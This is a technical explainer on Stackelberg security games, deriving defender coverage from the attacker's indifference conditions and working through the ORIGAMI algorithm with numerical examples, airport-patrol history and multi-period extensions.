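# Computing optimal defender strategies in Stackelberg security games from the attacker's indifference conditions

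## The defender's problem and what must be known to solve it

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of protecting a set of targets with fewer guards than targets. The defender, such as a police force, first sets how often each target will be guarded and cannot change these frequencies afterwards. The attacker learns the frequencies, perhaps by watching the site for some weeks, and then strikes the one target with the best expected outcome for the attacker. The defender's problem is to choose the frequencies that give the defender the best expected outcome, given how the attacker will respond.

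The defender can choose any assignment of guards, or randomize over assignments in any way, so there are very many strategies to search. The best strategy usually leaves the attacker indifferent among several targets, because as long as one target is the most tempting, the defender gains by moving guard time to it until another is equally tempting. Indifference between two targets is an equation, and in many of these games a few such equations can replace the search. Whether they can depends on the form of the game and on what the defender knows.

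### Origins

*Stackelberg equilibrium and Security Games* (Kroer, 2022) traces the model to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in 1934 to analyse competing firms and the advantage of moving first. The security version has a closer ancestor in inspection games, which grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). In a classic example by Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises, an inspector must spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods, while the other side counts the inspections and waits for a moment to cheat. In 1966 Maschler added "inspector leadership", in which the inspector does better by committing in advance to a randomised schedule. If the inspector chooses among places instead of time periods, the result is close to a security game.

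The model went into daily use at Los Angeles International Airport. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR, a program the airport police have used since August 2007 to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. By January 2009, its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. A related program, IRIS, schedules air marshals on commercial flights, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service began using it on a limited scale in October 2009. The US Coast Guard later adopted the model too. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) puts the savings to the US government at over $100 million, and proposes using the same model to divide scarce auditing effort among AI systems.

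### Targets, guards and payoffs

Suppose there are n targets and m guards, with m smaller than n. Each target has four payoffs. The attacker gets the uncovered payoff a_t from striking target t when no guard is there, and the covered payoff b_t when one is. The defender also has an uncovered and a covered payoff for each target. Here is a small game with four targets and one guard.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered (a_t) | Attacker, covered (b_t) | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
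|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | −10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | −4 | −6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

An attack on A with the guard elsewhere is worth 8 to the attacker and −10 to the defender. If the guard is at A, the attacker gets −2 and the defender gets 2. The two players' payoffs are on separate scales, so the attacker's 8 at A can be compared with the attacker's 6 at B but not with the defender's −10.

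The coverage probability c_t is the probability that a guard is at target t, and the list of all of them is the coverage vector. Each c_t lies between 0 and 1. Together they can add up to at most m, since no guard can be in two places at once. An attack on target t is then worth, on average,

c_t × b_t + (1 − c_t) × a_t = a_t − c_t × (a_t − b_t)

to the attacker. The defender's expected payoff has the same form, with the defender's own numbers in place of a_t and b_t. Coverage works at a different rate at each target: in the four-target game, a tenth of the guard's time takes 1 off the attacker's expected payoff at A or B, but only 0.5 at C and 0.2 at D.

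### Why the defender randomises

If the guard always stands at A, the attacker hits B and the defender gets −6. If the guard always stands anywhere else, the attacker hits A and the defender gets −10. The best fixed post is therefore A, which yields −6.

Splitting the guard's time equally among the four targets is worse for the defender than leaving the guard at A permanently. An attack on A is still worth 5.5 to the attacker, more than an attack on any other target, and the defender's expected payoff is −7. The defender does better by randomising with the right weights. If the guard spends half the time at A and half at B, attacks on A and B are worth only 3 and 1 to the attacker, while an attack on C is still worth 4, so the attacker chooses C. The defender now gets −2, even though the guard is never at C.

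All of this depends on the attacker knowing the frequencies but not the day's draw. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, distinguishes committing to a lottery from using a lottery to choose which fixed post to commit to, because in the second case the opponent sees the outcome before acting. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, conclude that if the day's assignment leaks, the defender's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from the fixed assignments, so it cannot exceed the best of them. In the four-target game that average lies between −10 and −6, whatever the weights.

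### Best responses, the attack set and ties

A best response is a target that gives the attacker the highest expected payoff under a given coverage vector. The attack set is the set of all best responses. When the guard splits time evenly between A and B, the attack set contains only C.

Now suppose the guard spends 50% of the time at A, 30% at B and 20% at C, which is the defender's best choice under the usual rule for ties. An attack on A, B or C is then worth exactly 3 to the attacker, and an attack on D is worth 1. The attack set is therefore {A, B, C}, and the attacker is indifferent among the three. The defender would prefer an attack on C, which is worth −1 to the defender, compared with −3 for B and −4 for A.

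So the model needs a rule for ties, and the literature has two. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender likes best; a weak one assumes the target the defender likes least. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) states the strong version as three conditions. The defender's commitment must be the best available, given how the attacker would respond to each possible commitment. The attacker must always respond with a target from the attack set, and among those targets must choose the defender's favourite. The frequencies above yield −1 under the strong rule and −4 under the weak one.

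Under the weak rule, an equilibrium may not exist, as Kroer shows with a small inspection game. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting an honest party, 6 by inspecting a cheating one, and 10 if cheating goes unnoticed. The other party gains 1 from cheating unnoticed, loses 9 when caught, and gets 0 for honesty. If the inspector inspects with probability p, the other party's expected payoff from cheating is 1 − 10p, so honesty is a best response once p reaches 0.1. At exactly 0.1, the other party is indifferent. Under the strong rule it chooses honesty, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.1. Under the weak rule it cheats, and the inspector's payoff drops to −9.6. To deter cheating under the weak rule, the inspector must therefore inspect with a probability above 0.1. But any such probability can be lowered slightly and still deter cheating, which raises the inspector's payoff, so no probability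 is best and no weak equilibrium exists.

A strong equilibrium always exists, which is a large part of why the field settled on it. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) calls it the dominant concept in algorithmic game theory, partly because it is suited to computation. Real attackers have no motive to break ties in the defender's favour. The standard justification, which *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) repeats, is that the defender can generally shift the frequencies a little to make the intended target strictly the best one for the attacker, but this argument has limits.

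In Kroer's inspection game, committing to an inspection frequency by announcing it first raises the inspector's payoff from −2 to −0.1. If the two parties move at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone) has the inspector inspecting with the same probability of 0.1, but the other party cheats one time in five. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove more generally that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those without commitment. Under the strong rule, this is because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in the simultaneous game, and a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour will then give it at least the same payoff.

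### Probabilities in place of assignments

With one guard, a coverage vector is a probability distribution over posts. With several guards, the defender chooses a probability distribution over assignments, each of which specifies where all the guards are at once. The number of assignments grows very quickly with the numbers of targets and guards. The dog patrols at Los Angeles had roughly 800, few enough for a computer to list, but Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that 100 targets and 10 guards have about 1.7 × 10^13.

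Almost all of that detail is irrelevant to the payoffs, which depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there. Jain, Tsai and colleagues, describing the airport model, note that a successful attack on terminal 1 does the same damage whether the guards were at terminal 2 or terminal 3. With four targets (A, B, C and D) and two guards, a lottery that sends the guards to A and B on half the days and to C and D on the other half covers every target with probability 0.5. So does a lottery that sends them to A and C on half the days and to B and D on the other half. The two lotteries therefore give both players the same expected payoffs against every possible attack.

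The defender can therefore work with n coverage probabilities and ignore the assignments until the end. For 100 targets and 10 guards, that means 100 unknowns and 400 payoffs. Listing every assignment would require about 1.7 × 10^13 probabilities and, for each player, a payoff table with about 1.7 × 10^15 entries, one for each pairing of an assignment with a target. The compact form is equivalent to the full one as long as the probabilities are implementable, meaning that some lottery over real guard assignments produces them. In the simple game, any vector is implementable if its entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than m.

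Linear programs and mixed-integer programs can both search the compact form. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear quantity (a weighted sum of the unknowns) under linear constraints, and computers solve even large ones quickly. A mixed-integer program also restricts some of the unknowns to whole numbers, which can make it much harder to solve. Kiekintveld and colleagues, for example, write the defender's problem as a mixed-integer program in which each target has an unknown that equals 1 if the attacker strikes it and 0 if not. The indifference method needs neither, but it requires stronger assumptions about the game.

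### What the simple method assumes

- Guarding a target always helps the defender and always hurts the attacker. In symbols, a_t is larger than b_t at every target, and the defender's covered payoff is larger than the uncovered one. This is weaker than assuming that one side's loss is the other's gain. Jain, Tsai and colleagues note that even an attacker whom the police catch may get something out of it, such as publicity, and the assumption allows that so long as success would have been worth more.
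- Guards are interchangeable. It makes no difference to either player which guard is at a target, and a second guard there adds nothing.
- Any guard can cover any one target. The Los Angeles checkpoints and dog patrols fit this well. Air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back, and so covers a whole tour of flights.
- There is one attack, on one target.
- The defender knows the attacker's payoffs.

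The last of these is the hardest to meet in practice. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the defender needs the attacker's payoffs to predict the response, whereas the attacker needs only the frequencies and doesn't have to know what the defender values. The attacker's payoffs therefore have to be estimated, and at Los Angeles security experts did this from intelligence and from the damage an attack could do. Recording the estimates is also laborious when there are many targets. In a test of IRIS on a week of 2,571 flights, four payoffs per flight would have required 10,284 entries. The designers had users rate attributes of flights instead, which took 114 entries.

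The Stackelberg model itself also assumes that the attacker observes the defender's frequencies exactly and then responds without error. Kroer counts both assumptions among the standard criticisms of the model. Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that the observation is always realistic, since undercover officers are hard to watch and surveillance costs money. But they show that when any guard can cover any one target, the defender's strong Stackelberg frequencies are also a best reply in the game where the attacker sees nothing, so the defender need not know how closely the attacker has been watching.

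## Computing coverage from the attacker's indifference

Suppose the defender wants an attack on target t to be worth exactly u to the attacker. The attacker's expected payoff from that attack is a_t − c_t × (a_t − b_t), so the defender needs

a_t − c_t × (a_t − b_t) = u.

Solving for the coverage probability gives the indifference equation:

c_t = (a_t − u) / (a_t − b_t).

The numerator is how much the attack's value must fall, and the denominator is how much it would fall if a guard were always at t. In the four-target game, an attack on A is worth 8 with no guard there and −2 with one. Lowering that value to 3 removes 5 of a possible 10, so a guard must be at A half the time.

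With any less coverage, the attack is worth more than u. Kiekintveld and colleagues therefore treat the coverage given by the equation as a minimum. If u is the attacker's best payoff, every target with a_t above u must have at least this much coverage. For a target with a_t below u, the equation gives a negative number, and the required coverage is 0 because an attack there is worth less than u even without a guard. If b_t is above u, the equation gives more than 1, so even a permanent guard would leave the attack worth more than u.

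Doubling all of the attacker's payoffs, or adding 10 to all of them, changes u in the same way and leaves the required coverages unchanged. Whoever estimates the payoffs can therefore choose any unit and any zero point.

### Finding the attacker's level

A lower u is better for the defender, as the proof below shows, but it takes more guard time. These are the required coverages in the four-target game at several values of u.

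| u | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |

The total falls as u rises, because each required coverage either falls or stays at 0. With one guard the total cannot exceed 1, so the defender can lower u only to 3. In general, the defender finds u by setting the total equal to m. *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources* (Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld, 2011) does this by search, guessing a value of u and adding up the required coverages. If they total less than m, the right value is lower than the guess, and if they total more, it is higher.

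If the defender already knows the attack set, no search is necessary. Adding up the indifference equations over the attack set and setting the sum equal to m gives

u = (sum of a_t / (a_t − b_t), minus m) / (sum of 1 / (a_t − b_t)).

Each term 1 / (a_t − b_t) is the guard time needed to lower the attacker's payoff at t by one unit, so the denominator is the guard time needed to lower u by one unit at every target in the set. The first sum in the numerator is the guard time that would lower the attacker's payoff to 0 at all of these targets, and subtracting m gives the shortfall.

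*Designing the Game to Play* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula in a larger problem, where the defender can also change the attacker's payoffs within a budget, for instance by fining poachers more in some parts of a reserve than in others. Many of the candidate changes require solving the game again. Lerma and colleagues show that the formula is simpler still if the attacker gets 0 from every guarded target. In that case, u is the number of targets in the attack set, minus m, divided by the sum of 1 / a_t. With one guard and three targets worth 6, 4 and 3 to the attacker, u is 2 / 0.75, or about 2.67, and the coverages are about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

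### The four-target game solved

The attack set in the four-target game is A, B and C. The amounts a_t − b_t are 10, 10 and 5, so the sum of a_t / (a_t − b_t) is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.2, and the sum of 1 / (a_t − b_t) is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. That gives

u = (2.2 − 1) / 0.4 = 1.2 / 0.4 = 3.

Putting u = 3 back into the indifference equation gives each target's coverage, and the coverages give both players' expected payoffs.

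| Target | Coverage | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 | −10 + 0.5 × 12 = −4 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3 | −6 + 0.3 × 10 = −3 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 | −2 + 0.2 × 5 = −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

No attack is worth more than 3 to the attacker, so the attack set is correct. Under the strong tie-breaking rule, the attacker chooses C and the defender gets −1.

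A wrong guess at the attack set fails this check. With A and B alone, the formula gives u = 2, but C is then unguarded and attacking it is worth 4. With all four targets, the formula gives u ≈ 1.89, and D would need a coverage of −0.44. The next section gives a systematic way to find the right set.

The police should divide extra guard time among the targets in proportion to 1 / (a_t − b_t). If they could add a tenth of a guard, u would fall by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. A and B would each get 0.025 of the extra time and C would get 0.05, because a guard at C lowers the attacker's expected payoff by only half as much as a guard at A or B.

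### Why no other strategy does better

Let u₀ be the lowest level the defender can reach (3 in the four-target game), and call the coverages required at that level the solution. For any other coverage vector the defender could choose, let u be the attacker's best payoff under it.

1. Every target must have at least its required coverage at u, or the attacker could get more than u there. If u were below u₀, the defender could not supply all of these coverages, since u₀ is the lowest level for which the guards suffice. So u is at least u₀.
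2. Let t be the target that the attacker strikes. An attack on t is worth exactly u, so the coverage of t is (a_t − u) / (a_t − b_t). Since u is at least u₀, this is no more than the coverage of t in the solution.
3. Guarding t can only lower the attacker's payoff from a_t, so a_t is at least u and therefore at least u₀. That puts t in the attack set of the solution too.
4. Under the solution, then, the attacker could strike t and get u₀, and the defender would do at least as well as under the other vector, because t has at least as much coverage. If the attacker strikes something else in the attack set, the strong rule means that the defender likes it at least as much.

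Splitting the guard's time evenly between A and B gave the attacker a payoff of 4 and the defender a payoff of −2. The solution lowers the attacker's payoff to 3 and raises the coverage of C from 0 to 0.2, which increases the defender's payoff by 1, to −1.

Kiekintveld and colleagues prove the same result using the attack set. They show that the solution's attack set contains every target that any other strategy could lead the attacker to strike. Under the strong rule, enlarging the attack set cannot hurt the defender as long as coverage of the targets already in it stays the same. To do better, the defender would need more coverage on the target under attack. That coverage would have to come from another target in the set, because every guard is already assigned, and the attacker would then strictly prefer that other target.

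The proof uses the assumptions of the simple game at different points. Because guarding a target always hurts the attacker, the indifference equation has a solution and the total coverage falls as u rises. If the guards are interchangeable and each can cover any one target, the defender can carry out the required coverages whenever they add up to no more than m. Step 1 also assumes a single attack, so that the attacker's payoff is the payoff from one best target. Only the last step uses the strong rule for ties.

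The defender's payoffs also come in only at the last step. The coverage calculation requires that guarding a target helps the defender, but the sizes of the payoffs don't affect the coverage. They do determine which target the attacker strikes under the strong rule, and what the defender gets. Suppose an attack on C were worth −20 to the defender without a guard and −15 with one. The coverages would still be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but C would now be worth −19 to the defender, so the attacker would strike B and the defender would get −3. This result depends on the rule for ties, since the attacker gets 3 from C as well.

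### Indifference here and in a Nash equilibrium

Indifference arises for different reasons in Nash equilibria and Stackelberg games. If both players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, each player's lottery must leave the other indifferent, because a player with one strictly best action would simply take it. In the Stackelberg game, the attacker doesn't randomise and strikes C every time, but is indifferent because the defender has pushed the attacker's best payoff as low as it will go.

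Lerma and colleagues argue that if a covered target is worth less to the attacker than the best target, the defender can lower the attacker's best payoff by moving some of that coverage to the best targets. For example, when the guard divides time evenly between A and B, attacks on A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 4. Moving 0.2 of the guard's time from B to C gives the solution, where all three attacks are worth 3.

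Bulinski and colleagues prove a similar result for finite leader–follower games in which the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a fixed action or a lottery that makes the follower indifferent between the reply the leader prefers and another that is worse for the leader. As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's expected payoff is linear in the lottery's probabilities, so the leader gains by shifting them in some direction until the follower is about to switch.

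If the defender and the attacker in the four-target game move at the same time, the attacker can't always strike C, because the guard would then stay at C and the attacker would do better elsewhere. The defender is willing to divide the guard's time among A, B and C only if an extra hour is worth the same at each. Guarding a target raises the defender's payoff from an attack there by 12 at A, 10 at B and 5 at C, so the attacker has to strike them with probabilities 5/23, 6/23 and 12/23. The defender's frequencies are the same as before, and the attacker still gets 3, but the defender's expected payoff is now −50/23, about −2.17. Commitment therefore raises the defender's payoff from −2.17 to −1 only by changing which of three targets, all equally good for the attacker, the attacker chooses.

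### When the best commitment is also a Nash strategy

A minimax strategy makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, which is what the indifference calculation produces. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in security games with one attack, the defender's minimax strategies are exactly the strategies the defender can play in some Nash equilibrium. Their proof compares the game with a zero-sum version, in which the defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. The attacker's incentives are identical in the two games. The defender's incentives also match once the attacker's probabilities are adjusted for the change in the defender's payoffs. In the four-target game, this adjustment changes the attacker's probabilities from 5/23, 6/23 and 12/23 to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. By a classical result, minimax and Nash strategies coincide in zero-sum games, so the defender's minimax and Nash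 strategies also coincide in the original game.

Nash equilibria of security games are therefore also interchangeable, meaning that any Nash strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy of the attacker. The attacker gets the same payoff in all of them, although the defender may not. When every guard can cover any single target, and no target has a covered payoff b_t equal to the attacker's lowest level, the indifference equation gives the defender's only minimax strategy, which is also the defender's only Nash strategy and only strong Stackelberg strategy.

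This minimax strategy can differ from the one that guarantees the defender the most whatever the attacker does. Suppose there is one guard and three targets, each worth 1 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for stopping an attack on the first, second or third target, and 0 for failing to stop one. The minimax strategy covers each target with probability 1/3, so an attack on the third gives the defender an expected payoff of 1. The strategy with the highest guarantee covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and gives the defender an expected 6/11 whichever target is attacked. It is better for the defender only if the attacker might act against their own interest or break ties against the defender.

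The defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy under Korzhyk and colleagues' condition that a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it. A schedule is a set of targets that one guard can cover together, such as an outbound and a return flight. The Los Angeles checkpoints satisfy the condition, since each covers one target, but the air marshals' tours do not. The same paper illustrates what can go wrong without the condition, using a small game in which one guard can cover targets 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together.

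| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender would much rather have the attacker strike target 1 than target 2. If the guard covers the first pair with probability p, the attacker gets 5 − 3p from attacking target 1 and 4 − p from attacking target 2. These are equal at p = 0.5, and if p is any higher, the attacker switches to target 2. So the defender does best by committing to send the guard to each pair half the time, and gets 9.5. This leaves the attacker with 3.5, although always guarding the first pair would leave only 3. The attacker is indifferent here too, but the attacker's payoff is not the lowest attainable, so the formula for u does not give the answer.

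If the two sides move at the same time, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, because the attacker never strikes them. The guard stays with targets 1 and 2, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the guard could also cover target 2 alone, the defender could cover targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time and only target 2 the rest of the time. An attack on either target would then be worth 3 to the attacker. The defender would get about 9.67 from an attack on target 1, and the best commitment would again be a minimax strategy.

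Outside security games, the best commitment can include an action that the leader would never choose without commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues give a game with two actions per player, in which the leader's action a always pays 1 more than b. In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader plays a and gets 1. But if the leader commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the follower is indifferent between its two actions and replies in the way the leader prefers, so the leader gets 2.5.

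When the attacker can strike two targets at once, the defender's best commitment can also differ from the equilibrium strategy against an attacker who cannot see the guard frequencies. In one example, one guard protects three targets. If the attacker strikes the first target, the defender gets −11 without a guard there and −10 with one, so the guard barely reduces the loss. The other two targets are worth −3 without a guard and 0 with one. The best commitment still puts the guard at the first target two thirds of the time, because that steers both attacks to the other two, and the defender gets −5 in total on average. If the attacker cannot see the frequencies, guarding the first target does not steer the attacks away. The guard then covers only the other two, the attacker strikes the first target for certain, and the defender's average total is −12.5.

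To see how often such cases arise, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. In each game they computed a Stackelberg strategy and checked whether any attacker behaviour would make it part of a Nash equilibrium. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the check failed in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of schedules grew. This is reassuring for air marshal scheduling, because marshals mostly fly pairs of flights chosen from a very long list. With two or three simultaneous attacks, the check failed in many games across most settings.

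Where the equivalence holds, results for one kind of game can be applied to the other. *Additive Security Games* (2022), for instance, uses it to apply one of Shi and colleagues' algorithms for changing the attacker's payoffs to games where both sides move at the same time. The equivalence does not settle the case where the defender faces several possible types of attacker. In this case, the best commitment is NP-hard to compute, so no known method is always fast, and Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a Nash equilibrium can always be found quickly.

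### When a successful attack destroys the target

So far the game has ended after one attack. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*, let the two sides meet several times. In each period, the defender announces new coverage frequencies and the attacker must strike one of the surviving targets. A strike destroys an unguarded target but not a guarded one. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures how much the players care about the next period relative to the present one.

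Let V be the attacker's expected payoff from the next period onwards if all the present targets survive, and V_t the same payoff if target t is gone. A strike on t is then worth a_t + δV_t without a guard and b_t + δV with one. These take the place of a_t and b_t in the indifference equation:

c_t = (a_t + δV_t − u) / ((a_t − b_t) − δ(V − V_t)).

The defender works backwards from the last period, where V and V_t are 0, and solves an ordinary security game at each step. The new term in the denominator is the future payoff the attacker loses by destroying t now. If it is larger than a_t − b_t, the denominator is negative, and guarding t makes attacking it more attractive, because a guarded target survives and can be attacked again.

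Iqbal and colleagues analyze a game with three targets, one guard, two periods and δ = 1. Target 1 is worth 1 to the attacker without a guard and 0 with one. Targets 2 and 3 are each worth 4 without a guard and −7 with one. In the last period, if all three targets survive, the usual formula gives u of about 0.62 and coverages of 38%, 31% and 31%. If target 1 is gone, the guard can concentrate on the other two, and the attacker's payoff drops to −1.5. Destroying target 1 in the first period therefore lowers the attacker's second-period payoff by about 2.12, which is more than the immediate gain of 1 from finding it unguarded. Over both periods, a first-period strike on target 1 is worth −0.5 without a guard and 0.62 with one.

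The defender's best first-period strategy leaves target 1 uncovered and covers targets 2 and 3 with probability 45% each, which makes all three worth −0.5 to the attacker. The strong rule then has the attacker strike target 3. The guard is idle for the remaining 10% of the time. If the defender gave that time to target 3 alone, the attacker would prefer targets 1 and 2, and an attack on either is worse for the defender. If the defender covered targets 2 and 3 more heavily, the attacker would turn to target 1, and guarding target 1 would make it more attractive to the attacker. In the one-shot game, spare guard time always helps the defender unless a target that is already guarded full-time is still among the attacker's best options.

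The defender's strategy changes abruptly as δ, the weight on the future, rises past 26/55, or about 0.47. Just below that value, the defender covers target 1 with probability 29% and uses all the guard time. Just above it, the defender stops covering target 1 and leaves the guard idle part of the time, although neither player's expected payoff jumps.

The result depends on the attacker having to strike in every period. Iqbal and colleagues also solved the example with an attacker who can hold back and get 0 for that period. Guarding target 1 then deters attacks on it as usual, and the defender again uses all the guard time. A random search through several thousand similar games in which the attacker could also hold back found no case where guarding a target made it more attractive. The requirement to strike may fit a military force already committed to an attack, but it doesn't fit a poacher,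 who can stay at home.

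## Finding the attack set

To use the formula for the attacker's level u, the defender must know which targets belong to the attack set. Four targets can form 15 nonempty sets, and 100 targets can form about 1.3 × 10^30. But with n targets, only n of these sets can be the right one, and the defender can list them by sorting the targets by uncovered payoff.

### Why only n sets need checking

Suppose the defender gives every target exactly its required coverage at a level u that the guards can reach. Every target with an uncovered payoff above u is then worth exactly u to the attacker. The attack set consists of these targets and any whose uncovered payoff is exactly u, which get no coverage. So if the targets are sorted from highest to lowest uncovered payoff, the attack set is always the top of the list, and the defender only has to find how far down it extends.

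In the four-target game, the candidates are {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. The set cannot be {A, C}. If it were, u would be at most 4, because an attack on C is worth at most 4. An attack on B is worth 6 without a guard, so B would need coverage and would also be in the set.

This holds only when no target has more than its required coverage. When the guard splits time evenly between A and B, the attack set is {C}, which is not one of the four candidates. At a level of 4, A needs only 0.4 coverage and B only 0.2, but both have 0.5. If the defender removes the excess, A and B join the attack set, which cannot hurt the defender under the strong tie-breaking rule.

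The covered payoffs don't affect the order of the list, but they do affect how much guard time it takes to lower the level, and so where the attack set ends. Shi and colleagues use this in a version of their problem where the defender can change the attacker's covered payoffs at a limited number of targets. The order stays the same whatever the defender chooses, except that a harsh enough punishment removes a target from the attacker's options. The algorithm goes through every pair of a candidate set and a target the attacker might strike, and its running time grows as n³.

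### ORIGAMI step by step

Kiekintveld and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference). It starts with no guards and lowers the attacker's expected payoff, adding one target to the attack set at a time.

1. Sort the targets by uncovered payoff, highest first. The attack set starts with the first target, and the level starts at that target's uncovered payoff.
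2. Calculate the extra guard time that would lower every target in the attack set to the uncovered payoff of the next target on the list. To lower the level by d, target t needs d / (a_t − b_t).
3. If enough guard time remains, and no target would need more than a permanent guard, spend the time. The next target then joins the attack set, and step 2 starts again.
4. Otherwise, keep the attack set as it is and lower the level as far as possible.

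If the remaining guard time is too short to admit the next target, the defender stops adding targets and divides that time among those in the attack set in proportion to 1 / (a_t − b_t), which keeps them all equally attractive. If a target reaches a coverage of 1, the level stops at that target's covered payoff, because nothing can make an attack there worth less, and some guard time may be left over. If all targets have been added before either happens, the defender divides the remaining time as in the first case, subject to the same limit of 1.

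This is the calculation for the four-target game.

| Step | Attacker's level | Guard time spent | A | B | C | D | Guard time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B joins | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C joins | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Remainder divided | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

To bring D into the attack set, the defender would have to lower the level from 4 to 1. That would take 0.3 more coverage at A, 0.3 at B and 0.6 at C, or 1.2 in all, but only 0.4 is left, so D stays out. Dividing the 0.4 among A, B and C in the ratio 1:1:2 lowers the level by 1 and gives the solution from the previous section.

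If the remaining guard time is exactly enough to lower the attacker's payoff to the value of the next target, that target belongs in the attack set even though it gets no coverage. Suppose one guard protects three targets, worth 4, 4 and 2 to the attacker without a guard and 0 with one. Lowering the attacker's payoff at the first two targets to 2 takes half the guard's time at each, which leaves none for the third. The attacker is then indifferent among all three. If an attack on the third target hurts the defender least, the attacker strikes it under the strong tie-breaking rule, and a calculation that left it out would understate the defender's payoff.

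For n targets, ORIGAMI runs at most n − 1 rounds and updates every target in the attack set in each round. Lerma and colleagues therefore give its running time as O(n²), meaning the number of steps grows no faster than n². With 100 targets, it makes fewer than 5,000 updates in total.

### Targets that need a permanent guard

In the four-target game, no target comes close to full coverage. The following game has three targets and two guards, and one target remains attractive to the attacker even when a guard is always there.

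| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, uncovered | Defender, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | −10 | −4 |
| Y | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Z | 6 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

ORIGAMI first lowers the attacker's expected payoff at X from 10 to 8, which takes 0.4 of a guard. Lowering the payoffs at X and Y to 6 takes another 0.4 at X and 0.25 at Y. All three targets are now in the attack set, and 0.95 of a guard is left. Dividing that in the usual proportions would lower the payoff at all three to about 4.07, but X would need a coverage of 1.19. Attacking X is worth 5 to the attacker even when a guard is always there, so the shared payoff cannot fall below 5.

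With u = 5, the indifference equation gives coverages of 1, 3/8 and 1/6. These total 37/24, which leaves 11/24 of a guard unused. The attacker gets 5 from any of the three targets. The defender gets −4 from an attack on X, −5 from one on Y and −4/3 from one on Z, so under the strong rule the attacker attacks Z.

This table shows what happens if the defender assigns the idle coverage, almost half a guard, to Y and Z.

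| Use of the leftover time | Coverage of X, Y, Z | Attacker's payoff from X, Y, Z | Attacker strikes | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3/8, 1/6 | 5, 5, 5 | Z | −4/3 |
| Divided between Y and Z | 1, 4/7, 3/7 | 5, 3.43, 3.43 | X | −4 |
| All at Y | 1, 5/6, 1/6 | 5, 1.33, 5 | Z | −4/3 |

Any extra coverage at Z makes it worth less than 5 to the attacker, who then has no reason to strike it. Extra coverage at Y does no harm, because the defender doesn't want the attacker to strike Y anyway. It also helps if the attacker breaks ties against the defender, because the worst outcome is then an attack on X, which gives the defender −4, instead of an attack on Y, which gives −5. In general, the leftover time can go to any target except the one that the defender wants the attacker to strike.

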